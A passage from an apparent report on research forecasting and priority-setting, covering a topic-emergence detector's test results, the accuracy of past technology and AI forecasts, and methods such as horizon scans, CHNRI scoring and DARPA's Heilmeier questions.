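The detector's 85 successes are 47 times the 1.8 expected from picking topics at random from the whole literature, but only 3.2 times the 26.7 expected from picking at random from the detector's own candidates. The first ratio is larger because it includes the gains from both of the detector's stages. Narrowing all topics down to the candidates raises the success rate about 15-fold, from 1.5% to 22.3%, and choosing 20 candidates a year then raises it another 3.2-fold, to 70.8%.

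The larger figure compares the whole tool with choosing topics at random, and the smaller one measures how much its final selection adds. Gracia judges the detector by the smaller figure, but a less careful seller could advertise the larger one. Planners don't choose topics at random, so the comparison with burst detection, which anyone can use, may be more useful to them. Burst detection already does 25 times better than chance across all topics. A customer would be paying for the detector to improve on that, and it finds nearly twice as many successes as burst detection and makes fewer mistakes.

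### How far to trust the detector's score

The 85 successes come from a retrospective test, and Gracia knew which topics had succeeded while developing the detector over several months. Trying many methods on the same data can produce a good score by luck. To estimate how high a score luck could produce, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best score from all the methods tried. None of these scores exceeded 47. The detector was also 2.5 to 5 times better than chance under nine variations of the verdict rule.

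This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the detector will work on new topics. Such a test can accidentally use information from after the period it is judging. Gracia found, for example, that one revision had seemed to work because its test used the later decline in COVID-19 research to judge topics from 2021. The 85 successes are also not all independent evidence, because a topic can appear on several years' lists, and they cover only 63 topic names. Outsiders cannot rebuild the detector because Loxyn keeps its design and its candidates secret.

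Gracia has therefore sealed six lists of new forecasts. For each list, Gracia computed a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and recorded proof of its date in the Bitcoin blockchain. No one can then rewrite a list unnoticed. Research funders could seal their own forecasts in the same way.

Only two of the six lists use exactly the detector that scored 85. Gracia will judge one in early 2029 and the other in early 2030. On past rates, a list of 20 random candidates would include four or five successes, while the detector's list would include about 14. If topics succeed independently, a random list would contain nine or more successes only about 2% of the time, so even one list could provide useful evidence. The list judged in 2030 is the cleaner test because Gracia sealed it about three months after its cut-off date. Gracia sealed the other 15 months after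 its cut-off date, when the papers of 2025 were already out.

### The comparison with eight research funders

Gracia used the same rule to examine eight research funders. For each funder and year, Gracia selected the candidate topics named in the most grants, up to 20.

| Source of the topics | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI (Britain's public research funder) | 35.8% | 14.2% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 10.0% |
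| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Wellcome | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| ANR (France's research agency) | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Random candidates | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| The detector | 70.8% | 2.5% |

Between 20.8% and 35.8% of each funder's topics succeeded, compared with 22.3% of random candidates. Gracia warns that differences of less than about ten percentage points could be noise, so most of the funders' success rates are hard to distinguish from the random one.

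This is weak evidence that funders choose badly. Gracia counted a grant only if its text contained the topic's exact name, and nobody has checked the matches by hand. Grant applicants often describe an idea in other words, especially before it has a settled name. Names also change, and Wellcome had funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before biologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. At first, the detector seemed to have found at least ten successful topics earlier than each of four funders did. Gracia withdrew that claim for all four funders after checking for older names.

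Ranking topics by number of grants probably disadvantages funders further, because it favours large topics, which have less room to triple. When Gracia counted only grants from the previous 24 months, UKRI's success rate rose to 44.2%.

Funders may have goals other than picking topics that will grow. A health charity may pay for malaria research for decades because malaria kills people, even if the number of papers barely changes. Funders also often support topics early. The NIH had named 56 of the detector's 63 successful topics in grants, typically nearly five years before the detector listed them. The NIH may therefore have helped pay for some of the growth that the detector found.

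### Growth is not value

A growing number of papers shows that researchers are paying attention to a topic, but the attention may be a fad. The number can also fall even when the work was worthwhile. COVID-19 was one of the detector's three failures, because researchers wrote less about it as the pandemic passed. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019 as researchers turned to large language models, although people still needed translations.

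Planners can use a list of rising topics to decide what to read about and which specialists to consult, but they need other evidence to decide what to fund. Gracia tested whether early growth in the literature could distinguish drug molecules that survived from those that were abandoned. Across 125 molecules, it scored 0.496, almost the same as guessing. Only 16 had been abandoned, so the estimate is imprecise, but it gives planners no reason to fund a drug just because papers about it are multiplying.

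## Correcting a forecast by the record of earlier ones

If 40% of similar past forecasts came true, a planner should start by giving a new one about a 40% chance, however confidently it is worded. That rate is hard to find. Gracia wrote rules in advance for judging emerging topics, but few older forecasters did anything similar, so researchers have had to make up rules decades later. The scores they give those forecasts range from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from the rules.

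### How researchers score old forecasts

Vague wording is the first obstacle to checking old forecasts. In 1964, experts predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019) points out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser's review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.

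One remedy is to give common words fixed meanings. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, counted "soon" as one to five years and "significant" growth as more than 15%. It left out forecasts that something "may" happen and treated "likely" as a firm prediction. This makes the scoring consistent, but a forecaster who meant a 65% chance by "likely" gets the same score as one who felt certain.

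Researchers also need a rule for how close a forecast's date must be. Mullins allowed an error in either direction of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the event happened in 1995, the forecast counted as a failure because the event came too early.

Some forecasts are only partly right, which a yes-or-no score can't show. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, let judges score each forecast between 0 and 1. A forecast that a device would do two things might get 0.5 if the device does only one. Each judge worked alone and could skip forecasts outside their field. Where judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

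A score also needs something to compare it with. Anyone can be right by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser suggests checking whether forecasters do better than a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or than a simple extension of the trend. Such comparisons are seldom available for old forecasts, so Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed:

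chance of success = (1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

Here *t* is the number of years from the forecast to the predicted date. The numerator is the number of years that count as a hit, and 59 is the number of years in which the event could happen. A guess ten years ahead has a 12% chance of being a hit, while one 30 years ahead has a 32% chance because more years count as a hit. The average for guesses 1 to 36 years ahead is 21%.

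Muehlhauser does not find this comparison convincing. One weakness is that the formula assumes every event happens within the 59 years. Many predicted events never happen, so a real guesser would probably score below 21%.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) down to "what?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", the second-highest rating.

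About 45% of the forecasts passed. About 80% of those in computing and communications did, compared with less than half in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright suggests that the computing forecasts did well because computing's falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967.

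Discussing the Hudson Institute's work in *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that anyone who extrapolated the pace of change up to 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport, drugs and daily life, and too little only in electronics. Lack of demand also held back some technologies. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them.

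Muehlhauser (2016) says in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. That statement is ambiguous, but they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, to a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have given the hundred on the main list a better chance than that. A reader in 1967 would have been about right to halve Kahn and Wiener's confidence.

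### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think tank's book, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide use because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity.

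The average score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by type of technology.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The three types that mainly handle information averaged 0.87, and the four physical types averaged 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as valid, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were valid, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If only scores above 0.5 count, the numbers fall to 32 and 27. This gap is smaller, but chance alone would produce one at least as large only about 3.5% of the time.

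### Larger samples, by method and horizon

Muehlhauser's commission built on earlier work for the US Defense Department. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti report that forecasts of up to ten years succeeded about 38% of the time and longer ones 14%.

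Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. A planner could therefore ask specialists which devices are possible and use measured trends, where they exist, to estimate the date.

Mullins expanded this research in 2012 to 1,055 verified forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that six of the eight methods in that study did significantly better than a random guess.

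The 2018 study covered only forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, and included population, economics and natural resources as well as technology. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 36% succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Computer and economic models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
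| Scenarios and games | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | Calculated | 21% |

According to Mullins's summary, every method beat guessing, but expert opinion scored below the 21% for a guess. The statistical test checked only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion was not, but that does not mean it was better.

The low score is also weak evidence against experts in general, because all but one of their forecasts came from RAND's 1964 survey. Some of those were badly worded, such as the forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942. Numerical methods also varied widely, succeeding 68% of the time in a NASA report on space but only 20% of the time in a United Nations report on farming.

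Among long-term forecasts, Mullins found no difference in success rate between time horizons. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than 20 years 37%. But the allowed error grows with the horizon, so random guesses also succeed more often. By Mullins's formula, they would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and roughly 30% beyond 20 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore beat guessing by about 22 percentage points, and the longest by only six or seven.

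Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. The other 187 had no date to compare. Many were forecasts of growth rates or population figures, but a forecast that a device would exist by 2000 was too optimistic if the device still doesn't exist.

### Scoring individual futurists

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject did not improve it at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so a planner should trust a forecast of cheap home robots more than a forecast of what they will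 do to family life.

Well-known futurists have very different records. Luu judged only 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions to be correct, and blames Kaku's excessive faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology. Arb Research, a research consultancy, scored the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Heinlein did much worse than the other two. These scores depend on interpretation. For example, readers have since discussed whether Heinlein's prediction about retiring to the moon implied that ordinary people would travel in space.

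A famous futurist's track record is a poor guide to how accurate forecasters are in general. People remember Asimov partly because some of his predictions came true, and a review of famous predictions from the 1960s will include few by forgotten writers.

### Why the scores differ so much

Differences in the treatment of timing explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose a writer predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but under the 30% rule it would be a failure because the drone arrived before 2013. The rate of about 70% for old topics in Japan's Delphi surveys is higher because it includes technologies that arrived late.

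Lenient judging raises some scores further. Kott and Perconti's figure rises from 76% to 81% if forecasts that were at least half right count as correct, and to 89% if a forecast only has to name a direction where researchers have made significant progress and still invest. Nuclear fusion would have met that last standard for decades without supplying any electricity to the grid. Kott and Perconti conclude that such forecasts can help to manage long-term research, and both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which manages research of this kind. The 76% figure is safer to use.

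Accuracy scores also depend on which forecasts are scored. Kott and Perconti excluded publications with too few technical details and individual forecasts that were too vague to judge. The remaining forecasts may be better than average, since a writer who can describe a device precisely probably knows more about it. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, so the accuracy of the other 43% is unknown.

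Some forecasts are also much easier to get right than others. Kott and Perconti's list includes a forecast that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one. Two opposite forecasts will usually produce one success and one failure, however skilled the forecasters are. Another study that Kott and Perconti describe, from 1981, contained 18 predictions about mental health care, and 13 had proved right 30 years later. That is 72%, but tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

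None of these scores counts the technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon that nobody predicted as from money spent on one that never worked. A planner can use past success rates to correct the probability of a forecast on a list, but not to identify technologies missing from it.

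### The differences that recur

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing and information technology did better than others. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found something similar in military forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues also found it for computers and robots, though they could not explain why from their data. These studies used different forecasts, judges and rules, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all three results.

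The evidence that numerical trends predict better than expert opinion is less independent, because Mullins worked on all the large studies and they share the same rules. The comparison of energy cost forecasts in the section on measured trends is separate from those studies and supports the same conclusion. But forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, and subjects with measured trends may be easier to predict by any method.

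Forecasts probably become less accurate the further ahead they look, although the studies disagree about how much. Kott and Perconti's forecasts looked at least 20 years ahead and still scored 0.76. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts that long as outliers, so their 14% is weak evidence of how such forecasts would have done under the same rules.

### AI forecasts were mostly too slow

Forecasts are usually too optimistic, but AI has recently been an exception. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems of which the best model then solved about 7%. The forecasters expected models to solve just over half by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model solved half in 2022. Steinhardt told a workshop that year that progress had been much faster than the forecasters had predicted (*Has Progress on Math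 been Surprising?*, 2022).

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament made the same mistake. They were specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to results that models later achieved.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
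|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. The superforecasters' good record on those subjects evidently did not carry over to AI, perhaps because they usually start by assuming that change will be slow.

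Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the following 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
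| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of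 2027.

Other experts came closer, but on an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The early solution doesn't prove this forecast wrong, because the forecast gave the probability of a solution by 2040, not the date of one. But a planner who took it as a reason to wait until the 2030s would have been unprepared.

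Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion supports a view he already held, although he lists forecasts he got wrong himself. The five underestimates are also not independent mistakes, because a better model raises the scores on several tests at once.

Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%.

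Like other forecasts, predictions of particular events in AI often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among those made from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

### Whether to discount the hype

Discounting the hype would have helped readers of Kahn and Wiener, but it would have made most forecasts of AI test scores worse. It would also have failed for solar and wind costs, where experts expected too little progress. A planner needs to know what kind of claim someone is making before deciding which way to correct it.

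Claims that a particular device will exist, or that people will change how they live, deserve a lower probability than the forecaster suggests. Engineers may fail to build the device, or few people may want it. Claims about a measured quantity that is already improving fast should be compared with its recent rate of change. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he often chose a point halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster trend since 2024, which then continued.

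The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. By Todd's account, AI company leaders were almost the only group that expected too much progress, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. A planner could reasonably have lengthened their timetables while raising everyone else's forecasts. Todd reports that events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so even that scenario of very fast progress was only slightly too fast.

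Planners should not raise every forecast about AI just because some earlier ones were too low. Fast progress on tests did not quickly change the whole economy, and Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Adjusting a new forecast

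Suppose a company says in 2026 that a machine that lets one carer lift a person out of bed will be on sale by 2036. The planner first restates this as a forecast that the earlier studies could have scored. Under the 30% rule, it would count as a success if the machine reached the market between 2033 and 2039. About 38% of comparable forecasts succeeded in the data from Fye and colleagues, so the planner starts with a probability of about 38%.

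The planner then considers what is special about this case. If the machine has passed a hospital trial, and the planner thinks such trials are twice as common among products that arrive on time as among those that don't, the odds double:

1. A 38% chance is odds of 0.38 / 0.62, or 0.61.
2. Doubling gives 1.23.
3. Converting back gives 1.23 / 2.23, or 55%.

If the planner starts from the 14% for longer forecasts, the same evidence raises the estimate to only 25%. The choice of comparison group can affect the estimate more than the trial does, so the planner should choose the group before looking at the details. The "twice as common" figure is a judgement, and the ratio should be closer to one if most of the old forecasts also concerned machines that had passed a trial.

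A source's own record can replace the general rate once it is long enough. In Mullins's study, all seven verified forecasts from one 1983 report on agriculture succeeded. Seven cases are too few to justify giving the report's next forecast a 100% chance. The planner could add ten imaginary forecasts with the study's average success rate of 36%, which puts the next forecast's chance of success at (7 + 3.6) / 17, or 62%. The choice of ten is a judgement, and it matters less as the real record grows.

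The table gives starting points for forecasts that have no such record of their own.

| New forecast | Starting correction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A computing or information technology will exist by a date 20 to 30 years away | About 80% | Albright; Kott and Perconti found 84% on the stricter count |
| A physical technology will exist by such a date | About 50% | Judgement, between Albright (under 50%) and Kott and Perconti (63% on the stricter count) |
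| A technology will arrive close to a date up to ten years away | About 38% | Fye and colleagues |
| A technology will arrive close to a date more than ten years away | 14% to 37% | Fye and colleagues for the lower figure, Mullins for the higher |
| Experts name a year more than ten years away | Allow ten years either way, if it happens at all | Mullins, from the experts' average error |
| Forecasters predict an AI test score several years ahead | Raise it towards the recent trend | Direction from Todd and Forecasting Research Institute; the amount is a judgement |
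| An AI company leader names a date | Multiply the wait by one to three | Todd, from only 18 months of forecasts |
| AI will soon transform GDP or employment | Do not raise it because test scores rose quickly | Judgement, based on Todd |

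## Choosing which open problems to work on

A planner can use a corrected forecast to estimate when a technology is likely to arrive, but needs other information to decide what to fund. Suppose the lifting machine for home carers has a 55% chance of reaching the market on time. One funder might leave the work to the manufacturer, while another might pay for research on how to train carers to use it. Funders need to judge how much a solution would matter (importance), whether more work could solve the problem now (tractability), how few others are working on it (neglectedness), and whether the answer is needed by a certain date.

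These judgements fit into a simple formula:

value of a grant = value of a solution in time × increase in the chance of getting one in time

Importance determines how much a solution would be worth, while tractability and neglectedness together determine how much a grant raises the chance of getting one. Suppose solving problem A would be worth $100 million and solving problem B $20 million. Many teams already work on A, so a grant raises its chance of a timely solution only from 80% to 82%. Hardly anyone works on B, so the same grant raises its chance from 10% to 25%. The expected value of the grant is $2 million if it goes to A and $3 million if it goes to B, even though A is five times as important.

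### When one forecast changes two priorities

Suppose a health ministry runs 1,000 rural clinics on diesel generators. Its planners expect solar panels with batteries to become cheaper than diesel around 2030, and only 100 clinics to still use diesel by 2035. Engineers propose two projects. One would cut each generator's fuel bill by $500 a year. The other would develop a sensor that detects when a battery is about to catch fire.

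If all the clinics kept their generators, the fuel project would save $500,000 a year. If only 100 still have them in 2035, it will save $50,000 that year and almost nothing soon after. Meanwhile, the number of clinics with a large battery rises from almost none to 900. The ministry will buy most of these batteries between 2030 and 2033 and keep them for 15 years, so a sensor that manufacturers can build into them by 2030 is worth far more than the same sensor ready in 2034.

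The forecast could be wrong, so the planners should also consider a slower switch. If they give the fast switch a 60% chance and otherwise expect 800 generators to remain, the expected number in 2035 is 380 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 800). The fuel project would then save about $190,000 a year, which might be enough if the project is cheap. Battery manufacturers have a strong reason to prevent fires, so the ministry should find out what manufacturers are already doing before it pays for the sensor.

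### The conservation horizon scans

Planners can only compare problems they know about. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. According to *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019), conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent much later. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, thought they could have foreseen the problem if they had looked. He has led a yearly horizon scan since 2009.

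Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe how the 17th scan worked:

1. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next 5 to 10 years. They consulted about 700 people and produced 96 issues.
2. The organisers removed six issues about current changes in funding and merged duplicates, which left 88.
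3. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. The organisers used three differently ordered lists, so that tired participants would not all neglect the same issues.
4. The organisers converted the scores to ranks. They identified three issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, but let participants argue for keeping them. In the end, 35 issues went forward.
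5. Each participant studied four or five issues that someone else had submitted.
6. At a workshop in September 2025, the participants discussed the 35 issues and scored each one again.
7. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks became the published list.

The median limits the influence of an enthusiastic minority. If 12 of the 26 participants rank an issue first and the other 14 rank it 30th, its average rank is about 17, but its median rank is 30.

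Novelty is a rough substitute for neglectedness, but a familiar problem can be neglected too. Deforestation would probably never make the list, even if few people were working on some important part of it. The participants also don't score tractability. One issue on the 2026 list is that appetite-suppressing drugs could reduce the amount of farmland, because people who take them seem to eat less beef. Nobody has yet documented such a reduction. Before funding research on it, a planner would have to ask whether anyone could separate the effect of the drugs from that of changes in food prices and trade.

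### How the first scan turned out

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) checked the 15 issues from the first scan against the scientific literature and news reports a decade later. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects and attention, six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

If moderate effects count, 11 of the 15 issues (73%) became important. That is a good result, though less impressive than Sutherland and Ockendon's summary suggests, which says "almost all" had increased in importance. Some verdicts also depend more on the attention an issue received than on its effects. For example, no company had permission to sell meat grown from animal cells until late 2020, so it can't have changed much farmland by the time of the review.

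The organisers judged their own list, and the 73% has no comparison group. A fairer test of the 2026 scan would also track the 20 issues that reached the workshop but missed the final list. If as large a share of them become important by 2036, the final round of voting will have added little. Outsiders could judge all 35 issues without knowing which ones the participants chose.

An issue that doesn't emerge may still have been worth listing. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which governments partly prevented through international agreements. In this view, a scan is meant to prepare people. But crediting the scan for the agreements would require evidence that negotiators acted because of it.

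The scan's budget was only £9,000 a year. Sutherland and Ockendon say it contributes to strategic planning at the Natural Environment Research Council, a British funder that helps pay for it. They also admit that they have struggled to find participants who understand the wide range of new technologies. Even so, the 2016 scan included artificial superintelligence, which the organisers now single out as having developed rapidly.

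### The CHNRI method

The CHNRI method is for comparing research questions on a health problem that a funder has already chosen. It takes its name from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. A panel of 15 experts developed it between 2005 and 2007 with money from the World Bank, according to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. A typical exercise has five steps:

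1. Funders and policymakers define the health problem, the people who should benefit, the period in which they expect results, how much risk they will accept and what returns they want.
2. Experts propose research questions. In *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, the organisers approached 348 experts, and the 74 who replied sent 406 proposals.
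3. A small group merges similar proposals, and experts score each question on every criterion. They give 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if they are undecided, or leave a blank if they don't know enough.
4. Other people with a stake in the research decide how much weight each criterion deserves.
5. The organisers calculate the scores and check how much the experts agreed.

Common criteria are whether researchers can answer the question, whether health services could deliver the result, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would help disadvantaged people. *Ideometrics*, a paper on ways to evaluate ideas, explains the calculation:

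score on a criterion = total points / number of answers, ignoring blanks

research priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of weights

Suppose ten experts consider whether researchers could find out if village health workers can safely treat pneumonia at home. Six say yes, two are undecided, one says no and one leaves a blank. The score is 7 / 9, or 78%. The table compares this invented question with two others.

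| Criterion | Treatment at home | A new vaccine | Genes that raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| Deliverable | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Prevents disease | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Fair | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Priority score, equal weights | 72% | 70% | 48% |
| Priority score, double weight on preventing disease | 68% | 74% | 44% |

Treatment at home ranks first if all criteria have equal weight, but the vaccine ranks first if preventing disease counts double. Organisers can also exclude questions that score too low on one criterion. If they required at least 60% for fairness, the vaccine would drop out. Funders should settle the weights and thresholds before they see the scores, or they could choose the ones that favour a project they already like.

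Because the scores are averaged, a question that nobody could answer would still get 75% if it scored 100% on the other three criteria, unless the organisers set a threshold for answerability. A score of 50% is ambiguous, because it could mean that every expert was undecided or that half said yes and half said no.

*Research Options for Controlling Zoonotic Disease in India, 2010–2015* defends using many scorers because this limits the influence of any one person's biases. Using many scorers doesn't remove biases that most of them share. Organisers can recalculate a ranking many times with random samples of the experts to estimate how much it depends on who happened to reply. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, a plan for a current exercise, aptly describes the final score as the scorers' "collective optimism" about an idea. None of the plan's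 seven criteria covers how much work is already under way, so a funder would need to check this separately.

### DARPA's eight questions

George Heilmeier, who directed the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for examining proposed programmes one at a time. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses them for every proposed research programme. The table applies them to an imaginary lifting aid.

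| Question, shortened | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Let one carer safely lift a person out of bed |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They send two carers, or use hoists that don't fit in many bedrooms |
| What is new, and why will it work? | A folding frame, which has already worked in a hospital |
| Who cares? | Care services that can't recruit enough staff |
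| What are the risks? | Falls, back injuries and people refusing to use it |
| How much will it cost? | $4 million |
| How long will it take? | Three years |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | No falls in 500 lifts, then no more injuries than with two carers in a trial of 400 homes |

The last question is especially useful because applicants must say in advance what would count as failure. Reviewers can also use the answer to see whether an exam is too easy. Even if nobody falls in 500 lifts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one fall in about 170 lifts. For someone who needs two lifts a day, that would mean a fall roughly every three months. Reviewers could ask for a larger test before the device goes into people's homes.

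Heilmeier's questions cover importance and tractability, but they don't directly cover who else is funding similar work or when people need the result. A planner can add both. The questions also produce no score, so someone still has to choose between two programmes with good answers.

Other funders, including the US health research agency ARPA-H (2024), also use the questions. Their popularity doesn't show that they help funders choose better programmes. To test that, DARPA would have to compare the programmes it approved with those it rejected, some of which other funders may have supported.

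### Whether research followed the lists

More than 200 published exercises have used the CHNRI method, but a funder can publish a list of priorities without changing its budget. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* examined what happened after one conservation list was published. Researchers asked people how relevant each question on the list was, then counted the review articles that had addressed it. Some of the most relevant questions had received little attention in ten years, including ones about freshwater and about whether conservation projects work. The count may have missed many small studies that nobody had yet summarised.

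*Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) describes how an AI-assisted search of 87 sources found over 8,000 research gaps, which experts reduced to 127 questions. Existing and planned EU-funded research substantially addressed only about 34 of them (27%). This is a useful first measure of how neglected these questions are, although national governments and charities may already be funding work on some of the other 93.

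Lists of actions have a similar record. *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years* (Watson, 2026) reviewed 27 priorities that international organisations set in 1980. Most were at best partly achieved, and in several cases things had got worse. The clear exception was protected areas, which now cover far more of the world than the strategy envisaged. The priorities may have been good but ignored by governments, so their poor record is not evidence that the experts chose badly.

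### A ranking of AI safety research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts problems into areas such as risk assessment but does not rank them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers to rate the topics they were familiar with on a list of 105, and 53 did so.

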